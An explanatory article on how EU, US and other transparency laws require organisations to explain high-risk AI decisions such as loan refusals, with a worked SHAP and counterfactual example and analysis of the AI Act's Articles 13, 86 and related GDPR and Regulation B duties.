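# How transparency and explanation laws shape the way organisations interpret high-risk AI systems

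## Who must explain what to whom

Transparency and explanation laws for artificial intelligence require organisations to disclose how they use AI systems in decisions about people, such as decisions on loans, job interviews, hospital treatment or welfare payments. In many cases, organisations must also give reasons for a particular outcome. The strictest duties usually apply to what the European Union calls high-risk systems, which the law singles out because of what organisations use them for. Credit scoring is one of the uses on the EU's list. The main EU law is the AI Act of 2024, whose requirements for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027. The United States, South Korea and other countries have their own rules.

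All these laws are difficult to apply in practice because the organisation that makes the decision often bought the software and cannot inspect how it works, and the person who receives the decision can see even less.

### Provider, deployer and affected person

The AI Act divides the work between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Both definitions are in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, and the amendment of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change them. A software firm that sells a credit-scoring model is a provider, and would still be one if it gave the model away. A bank that buys the model and scores its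 customers with it is a deployer.

One organisation can be both provider and deployer. Article 3 counts supply for a provider's own use as putting a system into service, so a bank that builds its own scoring model and runs it under its own name holds both roles. Companies that think of themselves only as users may also be providers. TRAIBER.NRW's *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a German guide for smaller firms, treats a company that licenses a finished service to sort its documents as a deployer. Under the same reading, the company becomes a provider if it builds its own tool around a freely available language model and offers it to staff under the company name.

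The affected person is the person the deployer makes a decision about with the system's help. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines dozens of terms but not this one. *Recital 13* notes that the use of a system may affect people other than the deployer. *Article 86* gives some of those people the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" when it relies on the output of certain high-risk systems for a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A loan applicant, for example, would ask the bank. The applicant has no dealings with the firm that built the model and may never learn its name.

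Information therefore has to pass from the provider to the deployer, and then to the people affected. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, describe three duties. The provider prepares technical documentation on the system's design, logic and performance. The provider also gives the deployer instructions for use, which cover what the system can do, where it fails and how to read its outputs. The deployer then explains individual decisions to the people they affect, but it depends on another company for the information it needs to do so.

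### Three readers of one decision

The three main audiences for an explanation are the deployer's own staff, the affected person and the regulator. They want different things from it, so an explanation that serves one can be useless to another.

*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) examines a system that screens payments for fraud. The model combines 250 decision trees and reads 87 inputs for each of about 4.2 million transactions a day, of which roughly 0.08% are fraudulent. Analysts who review flagged payments need to see which inputs triggered the flag so that they can override false alarms quickly and correctly. Compliance officers and regulators want tamper-evident logs from which they can reconstruct, months later, why any single payment was blocked, but such logs don't help a customer whose card has just been blocked at a till.

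Staff need explanations for human oversight, which requires that people can understand, question and override a system's outputs. A loan officer who sees only a score can follow or ignore it but has little basis for questioning it. Regulators need more depth. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a survey of financial regulation for the Bank for International Settlements, cites guidance from the international association of insurance supervisors that auditors and supervisors will require fuller technical information than policyholders. Affected persons need less technical information, in plainer words. Sovrano and colleagues point out that legal explanations may address a category, such as the "average" patient or customer, rather than each individual, which is why a bank can work from a template letter.

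### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found no commonly agreed definition of "explainability". US banking regulators use it to mean how an AI approach turns inputs into outputs. For the OECD, it means that the people affected by an outcome can understand how it came about. For Britain's bank supervisor, it is the extent to which a person can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards institute that is now under revision, distinguishes explainability from two related terms. Transparency covers what happened, explainability covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user.

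For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish transparency, interpretability and explanation. Transparency means making information about a system available, whether or not it explains any single output. A bank that posts a notice saying "we use automated scoring" is being transparent, but it has told a refused applicant nothing about the refusal. Interpretability is how well a person can understand how the system arrives at its outputs. An explanation is an account of why an output or decision came out as it did, which someone gives to a particular person for a particular purpose. Sovrano and colleagues treat explanations as answers to questions, spoken or unspoken. This is useful because "Why was I refused?" and "What would I have to change?" are separate questions, and their answers can seem to contradict each other.

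Some models, called inherently interpretable, hardly need a separate explanation. A points-based scorecard adds points for each fact about the applicant and compares the total with a cut-off, so anyone with the card can redo the sum. Small decision trees are just as easy to follow. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, acknowledge that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. But models quickly become too complex to read this way. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a toy neural network on three facts about law students, and even that had 941 weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output.

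For models like that, an organisation has to compute a post-hoc explanation, which software produces after the fact by probing or approximating the model. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this is acceptable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm, and that designers should build interpretable models instead. Lundberg and Lee started from the opposite concern, that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues lean towards letting financial firms use complex models where these perform better, with safeguards. The main question is how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose, which varies by task. A deployer that buys its system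 may not be able to choose which kind of model it uses.

Unlike a scorecard, a post-hoc explanation also raises the problem of faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation matches what the model did. Sovrano and colleagues note that if a model discriminates, a faithful explanation shows that it does.

### A loan refusal in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a model to predict the chance that an applicant will repay a personal loan. The prediction averages 0.80 across applicants, and the bank approves anyone who scores 0.75 or more. It refuses an applicant who scores 0.62.

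The most widely used way to explain a prediction is a feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced. It assigns each input a share of the difference between an applicant's prediction and the average prediction.

| Input | SHAP value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | | 0.80 |
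| Missed payments | −0.11 | 0.69 |
| Short credit history | −0.06 | 0.63 |
| Debt relative to income | −0.04 | 0.59 |
| Income | +0.03 | 0.62 |

The four values add up to −0.18, which takes the score from the average applicant's 0.80 down to this applicant's 0.62. The calculation doesn't use the approval threshold of 0.75, so the values explain the low score and only indirectly the refusal.

The SHAP calculation starts with no information about the applicant, when the best guess is the average, 0.80. It then adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the prediction. With all four included, the prediction is 0.62 whatever the order, so the changes always total −0.18. But the size of each change can depend on the order. Suppose that in this model heavy debt counts for more when the applicant has also missed payments. Adding debt lowers the prediction by only 0.01 if it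 comes before missed payments, and by 0.07 if it comes after. Missed payments come before debt in half of the 24 possible orders, so the average change for debt is −0.04, which is its SHAP value. Adding missed payments lowers the prediction by 0.08 before debt and by 0.14 after it, so their SHAP value is −0.11.

Lundberg and Lee write the same average as a sum over groups of inputs, a formula that comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players:

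φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φ(i) is the SHAP value of input i, n is the number of inputs, S runs over every group of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which those in S, and no others, come before i. For debt there are eight such groups. The empty group and the group of all three other inputs each get a weight of one quarter, and the other six groups get one twelfth each.

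Once we define what it means for an input to be absent, only one way of dividing a prediction among its inputs provably meets three conditions. The values must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get zero, and an input must not lose credit if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone must decide what "absent" means. A common approach is to fill the gap with values from other people's records and average the resulting predictions, as if the inputs were unrelated to one another. The number of groups is another obstacle. Four inputs make 16 groups, but the fraud system's 87 inputs make about 1.5 × 10²⁶, so software estimates SHAP values from samples or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

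### The same refusal as a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation states which change to the inputs would have changed the outcome. Wachter and colleagues, who brought the idea into this debate, give the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. They wanted an explanation that a company could give without revealing how its model works internally. They also believed that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contained no binding right to an explanation, but a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court has superseded that view.

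The statement for the invented applicant might read, "If your debt had been lower and everything else the same, your score would have been 0.76 and we would have approved the loan."

Finding such a statement is a search. The software leaves the model fixed and varies the applicant's record, looking for an altered record that gets the wanted score while staying as close as possible to the real one. In the version that Wachter and colleagues propose, it minimises

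λ × (new score − wanted score)² + distance between the two records

and raises λ, the weight on reaching the wanted score, step by step until the new score comes close enough. Starting again from different random points turns up other solutions, and a bank could offer the applicant several.

The results depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then add up these scaled changes. This tends to produce answers that change only one or two things, which are easier to act on. Their first attempts used a cruder measure and no limits on the values, and the search proposed values of 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. A nearby record may also be impossible to reach, for example if it requires undoing a missed payment. An applicant can at least try to pay down debt.

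The SHAP table and the counterfactual give different figures for the effect of debt, and both are correct. Debt has a SHAP value of just −0.04, and cancelling that would raise the score only to 0.66, yet the counterfactual raises the score by 0.14 by changing debt alone. The SHAP value compares the applicant's debt with the range of debts that other applicants have, and averages over different orders of adding the features, including some in which the missed payments have not yet been added. The counterfactual keeps the missed payments in throughout and changes debt to one particular low figure. In the model above, replacing this applicant's debt with the usual range of debts would raise the score to 0.69, and a debt well below the usual level would raise it to 0.76.

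In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a medical case in which the misreading is worse. A plot of SHAP values suggested that a patient's predicted risk of heart disease would rise with age, but the prediction fell when they varied the age in that patient's record. In the loan applicant's case, the mistake would be to take −0.04 to mean that debt hardly matters. Banks often explain refusals with reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "too many recent missed payments". A letter that gave reason codes for the two largest negative SHAP values would name missed payments and short credit history but leave out debt, the one thing the applicant could soon do something about.

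### What lawmakers want explanations for

Lawmakers want people to be able to contest a decision, which is hard to do when all they have is a number. According to *Recital 171* in the AI Act's preamble, as reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the explanation should give affected people a basis for exercising their rights. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium) tells businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. Explanations also help to correct errors. An applicant who learns that missed payments lowered their score can check whether those payments belong to someone else with the same name.

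Another aim is to detect discrimination, though explanations of single cases suit it less well. Wachter and colleagues searched for changes that would give one Black law student an average predicted grade. The changes were a higher entrance-exam score and being white, which showed that the model depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant, and that large-scale statistical analysis is generally better for finding systematic bias.

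Finally, explanations help people inside and outside the organisation oversee the system. A loan officer who can see that missed payments lowered an applicant's score can ask whether they all date from one hospital stay, and approve the loan despite the score. Financial supervisors want to hold firms accountable for what their models do, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that a supervisor will trust a model whose results nobody can understand.

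## What EU law requires of deployers

A bank that wants to buy a credit-scoring system must first find out whether the AI Act classes that system as high-risk, because most of the Act's duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems.

### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 of the Act sets out two categories of high-risk system. The first covers products such as medical devices, and their safety components, where the product laws listed in Annex I require an outside check. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Essential services include credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, and decisions on public benefits. The credit-scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's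 payment-screening system is not high-risk under that entry.

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category because they pose no significant risk to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples are systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions or do preparatory work for an assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning and authorities can ask to see it. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an essay from a Dutch research programme, warns that companies could use these exemptions to avoid the Act's safeguards. People affected by an exempt system have no right to an explanation under the Act.

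A loan-scoring system is unlikely to avoid high-risk status this way. Any Annex III system that profiles people, meaning it uses their personal data to assess matters such as their finances or behaviour, stays high-risk, as Hospes, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a legal study for Austria's social affairs ministry. Other cases are harder to judge. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to issue the final version, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

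### What the provider hands over

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must write the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. This file is for regulators and the bodies that check conformity, and the Act gives an ordinary deployer no right to see it.

The deployer gets the instructions for use instead. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists their minimum contents, which include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could make it less accurate and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Three entries concern interpretation:

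- under Article 13(3)(b)(iv), "where applicable", the system's technical ability to supply information that helps to explain its output;
- under Article 13(3)(b)(vii), again "where applicable", information that lets deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately;
- under Article 13(3)(d), the human oversight measures, including technical measures that make outputs easier for deployers to interpret.

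In the earlier loan example, the provider could meet the first requirement by stating that the software can compute SHAP values for each applicant. It could meet the second by explaining how to read those values and that about 62 in 100 applicants with a score of 0.62 repaid in testing.

### Whether Article 13 requires explainability methods

It is unclear whether a provider can satisfy Article 13 with good documentation alone, or must build in a method that explains individual outputs.

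Article 13(1) supports the stricter reading. It requires providers to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output, and a manual cannot make up for a design that prevents this. Recital 72 in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, goes further by calling for designs that enable deployers to understand how the system works. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as a direct source of the information in points (iv) and (vii). Günther and colleagues suggest that their "explanation cards", a standard format for explaining individual outputs, could also help with Article 13. These last two sources show that such methods are useful for compliance, but not that the Act requires them.

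Panigutti and colleagues disagreed in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023), an analysis of the draft law. They argued that the draft neither required explainable-AI techniques nor banned black-box systems, but relied on documentation and human oversight. The words "where applicable" in the final text support their reading, because a provider whose system cannot explain its outputs could say that it has nothing to report under point (iv).

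The text seems to require that the deployer be able to interpret the output, without specifying the method. Documentation is enough for a points-based scorecard. But if a model has hundreds of decision trees, it is hard to see how a loan officer could use a manual to interpret an output of 0.62 for one applicant. Harmonised standards may eventually settle what providers do.

The uncertainty is awkward for deployers because their own duty to explain decisions, in Article 86, is not qualified by "where applicable". A bank could buy a system whose provider lawfully supplied no explanation method and still owe each refused applicant an explanation. The European Parliament's draft of the right referred to Article 13(1), but the final text dropped the reference. Hospes and colleagues argue that the two provisions remain linked in practice, since a deployer cannot explain a system that it cannot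 interpret. A careful buyer would therefore check what explanations the system can support before signing the contract.

### Human oversight and everyday duties

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers should be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For interpretation, the article mentions the "tools and methods available", wording that again allows for such tools without clearly requiring them.

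Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to staff who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank would struggle to meet this duty if its loan officers could see the score but only head office could reverse a refusal. Officers don't have to re-examine every case, though. According to the Research Institute's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses that accompanies the Austrian study, Article 14 requires general supervision of the system.

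The 2026 amendment weakened a separate duty to train staff. Article 4, which covers AI systems of every risk level, used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure sufficient AI literacy. They now have to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent.

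Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and, where they control the input data, to ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. Banks meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law.

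Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months. Article 86 sets no time limit for requesting an explanation, so if an applicant asks a year after a refusal, the bank may have already deleted the records it would need to answer. Banks keep these logs under financial services law, which may require a longer period.

Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must also tell those people that the system is in use. The article does not mention the right to an explanation, but under Recital 93 deployers should also tell people about that right, and Hospes and colleagues recommend reading the duty broadly enough to include it. The Research Institute suggests informing people when the deployer collects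 their data and again in the decision letter.

Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27 applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, so it covers the bank. In the assessment, the bank describes where and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how human oversight will work and what it will do if something goes wrong. The bank must consider the provider's instructions when identifying the risks, and report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems.

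### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it meets any of the three criteria in Article 25(1), according to *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The criteria are putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifying such a system, and changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

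A deployer can easily become a provider by accident if it changes what a system is used for. If a bank starts using a general-purpose chatbot to judge whether applicants are creditworthy, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The bank must then write technical documentation and instructions for use, even though it may not be able to inspect the model.

The original provider must hand over necessary information and give reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In 2026, the European Union added this duty to the Act's main list of finable breaches, along with the duty of component suppliers to set out in writing what information and access they will provide.

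### The right to explanation, phrase by phrase

Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure (point 2). It therefore does not cover a medical device that is high-risk only under Annex I. The decision must also have legal effects on the person, or affect them to a similarly significant degree, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

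An approved loan would not normally trigger the right. A refusal may, but this is uncertain because legal scholars disagree on whether a purely financial disadvantage harms a fundamental right. Parliament's draft mentioned harm to "socio-economic well-being", but the final text does not. Hospes and colleagues think that financial harm can qualify, depending on its type and extent, and stress that the wording gives weight to how the affected person sees the harm.

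The right covers only decisions that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output". Recital 171 is narrower and refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, so some commentators conclude that the right excludes decisions the system only partly prepared. Hospes and colleagues reject this because recitals are not binding and the article does not include the word "mainly". In their view, the output need only be relevant and play more than a minor role. The right can apply even when a person makes the final decision.

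The phrase is harder to apply when a bank buys a finished score from a credit bureau. The bureau is the deployer because it runs the AI system, but the bank refuses the loan. The Austrian study suggests that the score itself counts as a preliminary decision, so the applicant can probably demand an explanation from the bureau.

Explanations must be "clear and meaningful". The Research Institute tells businesses to avoid technical language, to be as complete as they can and to judge an explanation by whether the affected person could use it to exercise their rights. The more serious the harm, the more the explanation should contain. BEUC, the umbrella body for Europe's consumer organisations, goes further in its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that an explanation should allow consumers to spot possible breaches of the Act, such as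 ineffective human oversight or poor-quality data, and then complain to the market surveillance authority. It also wants deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request. The text of Article 86 does not go that far, and a bank would be reluctant to volunteer information that could be used against it.

The "role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" is fairly easy to describe. The deployer should say at what stage it used the system and for what purpose, how much the output influenced the decision, and whether a person could change the result and did so. The Research Institute considers it enough to describe the system's contribution as low, medium or high.

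Lawyers disagree most about the "main elements of the decision taken". Parliament's draft had required "the main parameters" and "the related input data". The final text uses the broader word "elements" but no longer mentions input data. Hospes and colleagues argue that deployers must disclose the data anyway, since people can hardly contest a decision without knowing what information about them went into it. They argue that deployers must also disclose the weight of each factor, because this can reveal discrimination. They cite a narrower view from the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, that deployers need to say which inputs had the most influence only if those inputs count as main elements of the decision. Hospes and colleagues do not expect companies to publish their code.

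Explanation methods cover only part of this, since SHAP values explain the applicant's score but not the bank's cut-off. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues more broadly that explainability focuses on the algorithm and neglects the social setting of the decision.

The table applies the four phrases to an automatic loan refusal, to a refusal that a loan officer signs, and to an AI safety system that leads a grid operator to cut off a household's electricity.

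| Phrase | Automatic refusal | Refusal signed by a loan officer | Electricity cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on the basis of the output" | Yes: the score was below the cut-off | Yes, if the score carried real weight; doubtful if the officer refused for unrelated reasons | Irrelevant, because Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure |
| "clear and meaningful" | A plain letter that the applicant can use to check and contest the refusal | The same, covering the officer's reasons too | No duty under Article 86 |
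| "role of the AI system" | The model scored the application and a fixed rule rejected it, with no human review | The model supplied a score; the officer could depart from it, but did not | No duty under Article 86 |
| "main elements of the decision" | Missed payments, short credit history and debt, how much each counted, and the cut-off | The same, plus anything the officer added, such as doubts about a payslip | No duty under Article 86 |

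The grid operator still has its other duties as the deployer of a high-risk system, including human oversight. The Research Institute adds that the duty to tell people about the system's use also covers critical infrastructure if the system helps to make decisions about those people. The household could then know that AI was involved but have no right under the AI Act to demand the reasons.

The Act also leaves out practical details such as the deadline for answering requests. Hospes and colleagues recommend borrowing the GDPR's rules, which require a free answer within one month and allow two more months for complex requests. They add that trade secrets may limit what a company discloses but probably do not justify refusing an explanation altogether.

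### How the right gives way to the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when the law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. If an organisation relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person to have a human step in, to put their point of view and to contest the decision.

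Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether an organisation makes such decisions about them. If it does, they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decisions' significance and likely consequences for them. Neither article contains the word "explanation", which appears only in Recital 71. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the long academic dispute over whether the GDPR created a right to explanation, before the 2025 court ruling confirmed that it did.

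These rights cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt the GDPR right's effectiveness, partly because so many decisions fall outside it. Case law has narrowed this gap. A credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so the GDPR right may still cover a refusal signed by a loan officer.

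Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right applies only "to the extent that" EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. BEUC reads this to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. The drafting history supports that view. Under Parliament's version, the new right applied regardless of the GDPR, but the final text replaced this with the present clause. Hospes and colleagues argue instead that both rights can apply together. They point out that the GDPR does not expressly require a description of the system's role in the procedure, so on that point the right in Article 86 is not "otherwise provided for". Their reading fits the words "to the extent that" better, although only the court can settle the matter.

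The difference is small for the automatic refusal, because the bank owes an explanation under the GDPR on either reading and could cover the system's role in an extra sentence or two. Article 86 adds more when the GDPR does not apply. AlgoSoc gives the example of a public body whose algorithm flags suspected benefit fraud for officials to investigate but does not make the final decision. Another example is a system that works with anonymous or aggregated data.

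In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changing the GDPR by rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make fully automated decisions. A lender could then rely on the contract condition even if a person could have made the decision. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment of July 2026, which did not change the GDPR. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, from October 2026, still describes Article 22 in its original form.

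### When the duties start

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The *Article 113* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the current timetable, and the final row below comes from Article 111.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Most rules on penalties |
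| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 6 to 27 for Annex III systems, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 6 to 27 for Annex I systems, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dismissed the changes as mostly cosmetic. In her view, the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and lawmakers delayed the rules without fixing that. BEUC, by contrast, worries that the right to explanation will become a formality unless the EU issues clear guidelines.

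Many systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market or in service when the rules start, until someone changes their design significantly. Once one unit qualifies, the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If a provider sells its first copy of a scoring model in November 2027, an identical copy that a bank buys in 2029 is also exempt. Models that banks build for themselves can also qualify. The original Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which leaves room for argument over whether routine retraining on new repayment data counts. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

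### Whether Article 86 already applies

The postponement covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which contain Articles 6 to 27. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On a plain reading, Article 113 sets no separate date for it, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86 when they rewrote Article 113 in July 2026. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86 and December 2027 for Article 26, but the Article 86 date also matches the original timetable, so that page may be out of date.

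One argument against this reading is that Article 86 depends on rules that do not yet apply. It covers high-risk systems, but Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. Article 13, which gives deployers the information they need for an explanation, does not apply until then either. A defender of the plain reading could reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and the list already exists.

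Article 111(2) is a more serious difficulty because it exempts operators of older systems, which the Act defines to include deployers, from the whole regulation except its prohibitions. Every system in use now was on the market before December 2027, so on a literal reading no private deployer can owe an Article 86 explanation yet. Even after that date, an applicant whose bank still uses an unchanged older model would have no right under Article 86 and would have to rely on the GDPR. However, the preamble to the 2026 amendment discusses the exemption in terms of selling and using further units without new obligations or certification, which suggests that lawmakers had product rules in mind rather than the rights of affected people.

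The literal wording of Article 111 favours the view that there is no enforceable right before December 2027, at least for private deployers. No EU institution appears to have taken a public position on this since the amendment. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gives August 2026 as the starting date, but it predates the amendment. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed, without distinguishing between chapters.

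### Fines for failing to explain

Article 99(4) allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the duties it lists. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower figure. The list includes the deployer's duties in Article 26 but not the right to explanation in Article 86, and the Research Institute concludes that breaches of that right carry no direct sanction. Under this list, a bank can therefore be fined for failing to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, but not for refusing to explain a decision.

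National law may fill the gap. Article 99(1) requires each member state to set penalties for any infringement of the Act by operators, which is broad enough to cover Article 86. The 2026 amendment also allows the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to fine breaches that Article 99(4) does not list. This power covers certain systems built on general-purpose models and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. It applies to deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group as the provider. It could therefore apply to a technology company that screens its own job applicants with a system built on its own language model, but not to an ordinary employer that bought the same system.

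Affected people can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, and consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act. The Research Institute thinks Austrian law might also allow claims for compensation. AlgoSoc suggests that it could sometimes be easier to ask a national court to order disclosure of the system's technical documentation, logs and instructions for use than to argue that Article 86 applies.

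## What the United States, South Korea and other countries require

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, decades before machine-learning models reached consumer lending. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, which sets out the details. It covers every kind of refusal, whether by a loan officer, a scorecard or a purchased AI model.

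### The reasons an American lender must give

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, publishes the rule as *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender must tell an applicant the outcome within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must put a refusal in writing unless it handled no more than 150 applications in the previous year. The refusal must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender has another 30 days to reply.

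The lender must state the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Two common explanations are not enough: that the refusal followed the lender's internal policies, and that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score. In the earlier loan example, the bank could not simply write that the applicant scored 0.62 and needed 0.75.

The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must describe factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". The letter must include every principal reason, even one such as the age of the applicant's car, which the applicant may not see as relevant to repaying a loan. Lenders can use any of several methods to select the reasons.

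In the loan example, a bank that named missed payments, credit history and debt would stay within the suggested limit of four reasons. If it left out debt, it would have to argue that debt was not a principal reason, and the commentary gives no threshold for deciding which reasons are principal.

The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, "length of residence" is enough, and the letter need not say that the period was too short. The bank could list "length of credit history" and "debt relative to income" without saying how much each mattered or what level of debt would have been acceptable. Some lawyers think the EU's right to explanation requires much more than this, but the American applicant gets these reasons without having to know that an algorithm was involved.

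The commentary also covers decisions that a model and a person make together. The reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the model rejects the application, the letter must give factors from the model. If the application passes the model and a loan officer then refuses it, the letter must give the officer's reasons. If the score falls in a grey band that leaves the decision to the officer, and the officer refuses the application, the letter must give reasons from both stages.

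### The withdrawn circulars on AI

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. In Circular 2022-03, it told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and that they are not excused because a model is too opaque to understand. In Circular 2023-03, it addressed lenders that pick reasons from the checklist on the regulator's sample form. As quoted by Compliance Alliance, a lender breaks the law if its reasons are "overly broad, vague" or otherwise fail to inform the applicant.

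The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

The underlying duty has hardly changed, because the withdrawn circulars only interpreted Regulation B. The regulation has no exception for complex models, and its commentary still requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal. A lender that cannot work out why its model refused someone cannot meet that requirement. Lenders no longer have the regulator's public commitment to reading the rule this way. Consumers can still sue, and the NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, advises lawyers on how to use the circulars in court.

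### When Colorado's law applies

Regulation B covers only credit. Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered high-risk systems in many fields, but it never took effect. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled it out as "excessive State regulation", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

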